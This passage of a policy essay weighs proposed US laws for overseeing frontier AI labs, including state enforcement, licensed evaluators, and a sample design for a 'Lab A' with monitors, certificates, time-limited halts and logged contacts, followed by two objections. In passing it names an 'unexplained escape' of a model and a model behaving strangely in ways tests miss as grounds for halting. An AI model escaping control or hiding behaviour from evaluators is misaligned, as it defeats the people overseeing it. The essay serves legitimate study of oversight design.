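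Other states have tried different routes. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But attorneys general have political ambitions. Missouri's attorney general demanded documents because chatbots had ranked Trump badly. A lab could also face opposite demands from two states at once.

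Congress decides how much authority states have. The July bill would have let state attorneys general enforce its transparency and verification rules, but not its emergency orders. It would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects. Hashim and colleagues point out that the three main December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

Private evaluators could test models without having the power to stop them. The July bill would license these evaluators and require them to warn the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, collect fees from labs that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each audit so that labs can't choose a friendly one.

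These evaluators would still depend on the official who grants their licences. Under the July bill, that official would be a new under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that all the other under secretaries of commerce are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and suggests that the difference is an accident of drafting. The bill's licensing rules require evaluators to be independent of the AI industry but not of the government. An under secretary who disliked an evaluator's findings could declare its methods obsolete, which is one of the grounds for revoking a licence.

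### A design for Lab A

The best available design probably splits authority among several of these holders, so that no one person can both find a problem and decide how long a lab must wait. Suppose Congress passes a law that applies to every frontier lab and has the following parts.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Monitors | Four federal employees read Lab A's safety records for fixed three-year terms, and a second team elsewhere checks their reports. They may not ask for changes to a model's lawful answers. |
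| Testing | A clearinghouse picks an accredited evaluator by lot to test any model above a set score before internal use or release. |
| Certificate | If the evaluator certifies the safeguards, Lab A may start 10 days later. If not, it must wait, unless the Secretary or a judge overrules the evaluator in a published decision. |
| Halt | The Commerce Secretary may stop a model for seven days for a reason on a closed list, which includes a missing test or an unexplained escape. A longer halt needs a judge's order, for up to 45 days at a time. |
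| Contacts | Lab A and the government both log every conversation about a pending decision. Judges and senior members of both parties in Congress can read the logs. |
| Opinions | Lab A or its users can sue the government for damages if officials use these powers to change lawful answers. |
| States | Attorneys general receive the evaluators' reports and can sue a lab that starts without permission. |
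| Expiry | The law lapses after five years unless Congress renews it. |

The design leaves out the designated director because a director's political request is hard to tell apart from ordinary boardroom discussion. It also leaves out the special share because the share's veto has no natural time limit.

Lab A's managers apply to use their new model in research. On the fourth day the evaluator notices that an important test used an earlier version of the model, and refuses the certificate. Lab A repeats the test, and the evaluator certifies the result on the tenth day. The work starts on the twentieth day without anyone in the government having had to decide anything.

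When Lab A later applies to release the model, an aide to the Secretary phones to mention the model's answers about tariffs. The managers log the call. The Secretary can still halt the release for a week, which would cost Lab A about $350 million, compared with roughly $1 billion for the three-week delay in the earlier example. To halt it for longer, she would have to persuade a judge who can read the log. She still has some leverage, but much less than before, and using it is riskier.

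### Two objections

A safety advocate would say the design demands proof from the government when nobody can have it. Suppose the evaluator is satisfied, but the monitors have seen a model behaving strangely in ways the tests don't measure. The Secretary would have seven days to convince a judge, while Lab A could send a dozen of the world's best experts to say the behaviour is harmless. The government would probably lose. In June 2026 the government held back two labs' models without going to court, and got changes to both. Hashim made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft bill.

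The certificate partly addresses this, because Lab A has to satisfy an evaluator before it can start, but the evaluator could be wrong. To cover that case, Congress could lower the standard of proof for the first judge's order, so that the Secretary would need only reasonable grounds for concern, not evidence of imminent harm. However, this would also make a politically motivated halt easier to defend.

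A civil libertarian would be more worried about what happens to the law later. Congress could change the law's limits, and the monitors, logs and halting power would already be in place at every frontier lab. After a terrorist attack or a contested election, Congress could add "foreign propaganda" or "incitement" to the closed list with a single sentence. By then the president could have filled the Commerce Department with loyal people, and judges rarely rule against a government in the first weeks of an emergency. On this view, it is safer never to build the oversight system.

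Without the law, officials could still pressure labs through export controls and purchasing bans, but those powers don't put federal employees inside the labs, as the law would. Its expiry date would force Congress to vote on keeping them there, although by then the agency and the evaluators would have staff and budgets that depended on renewal.
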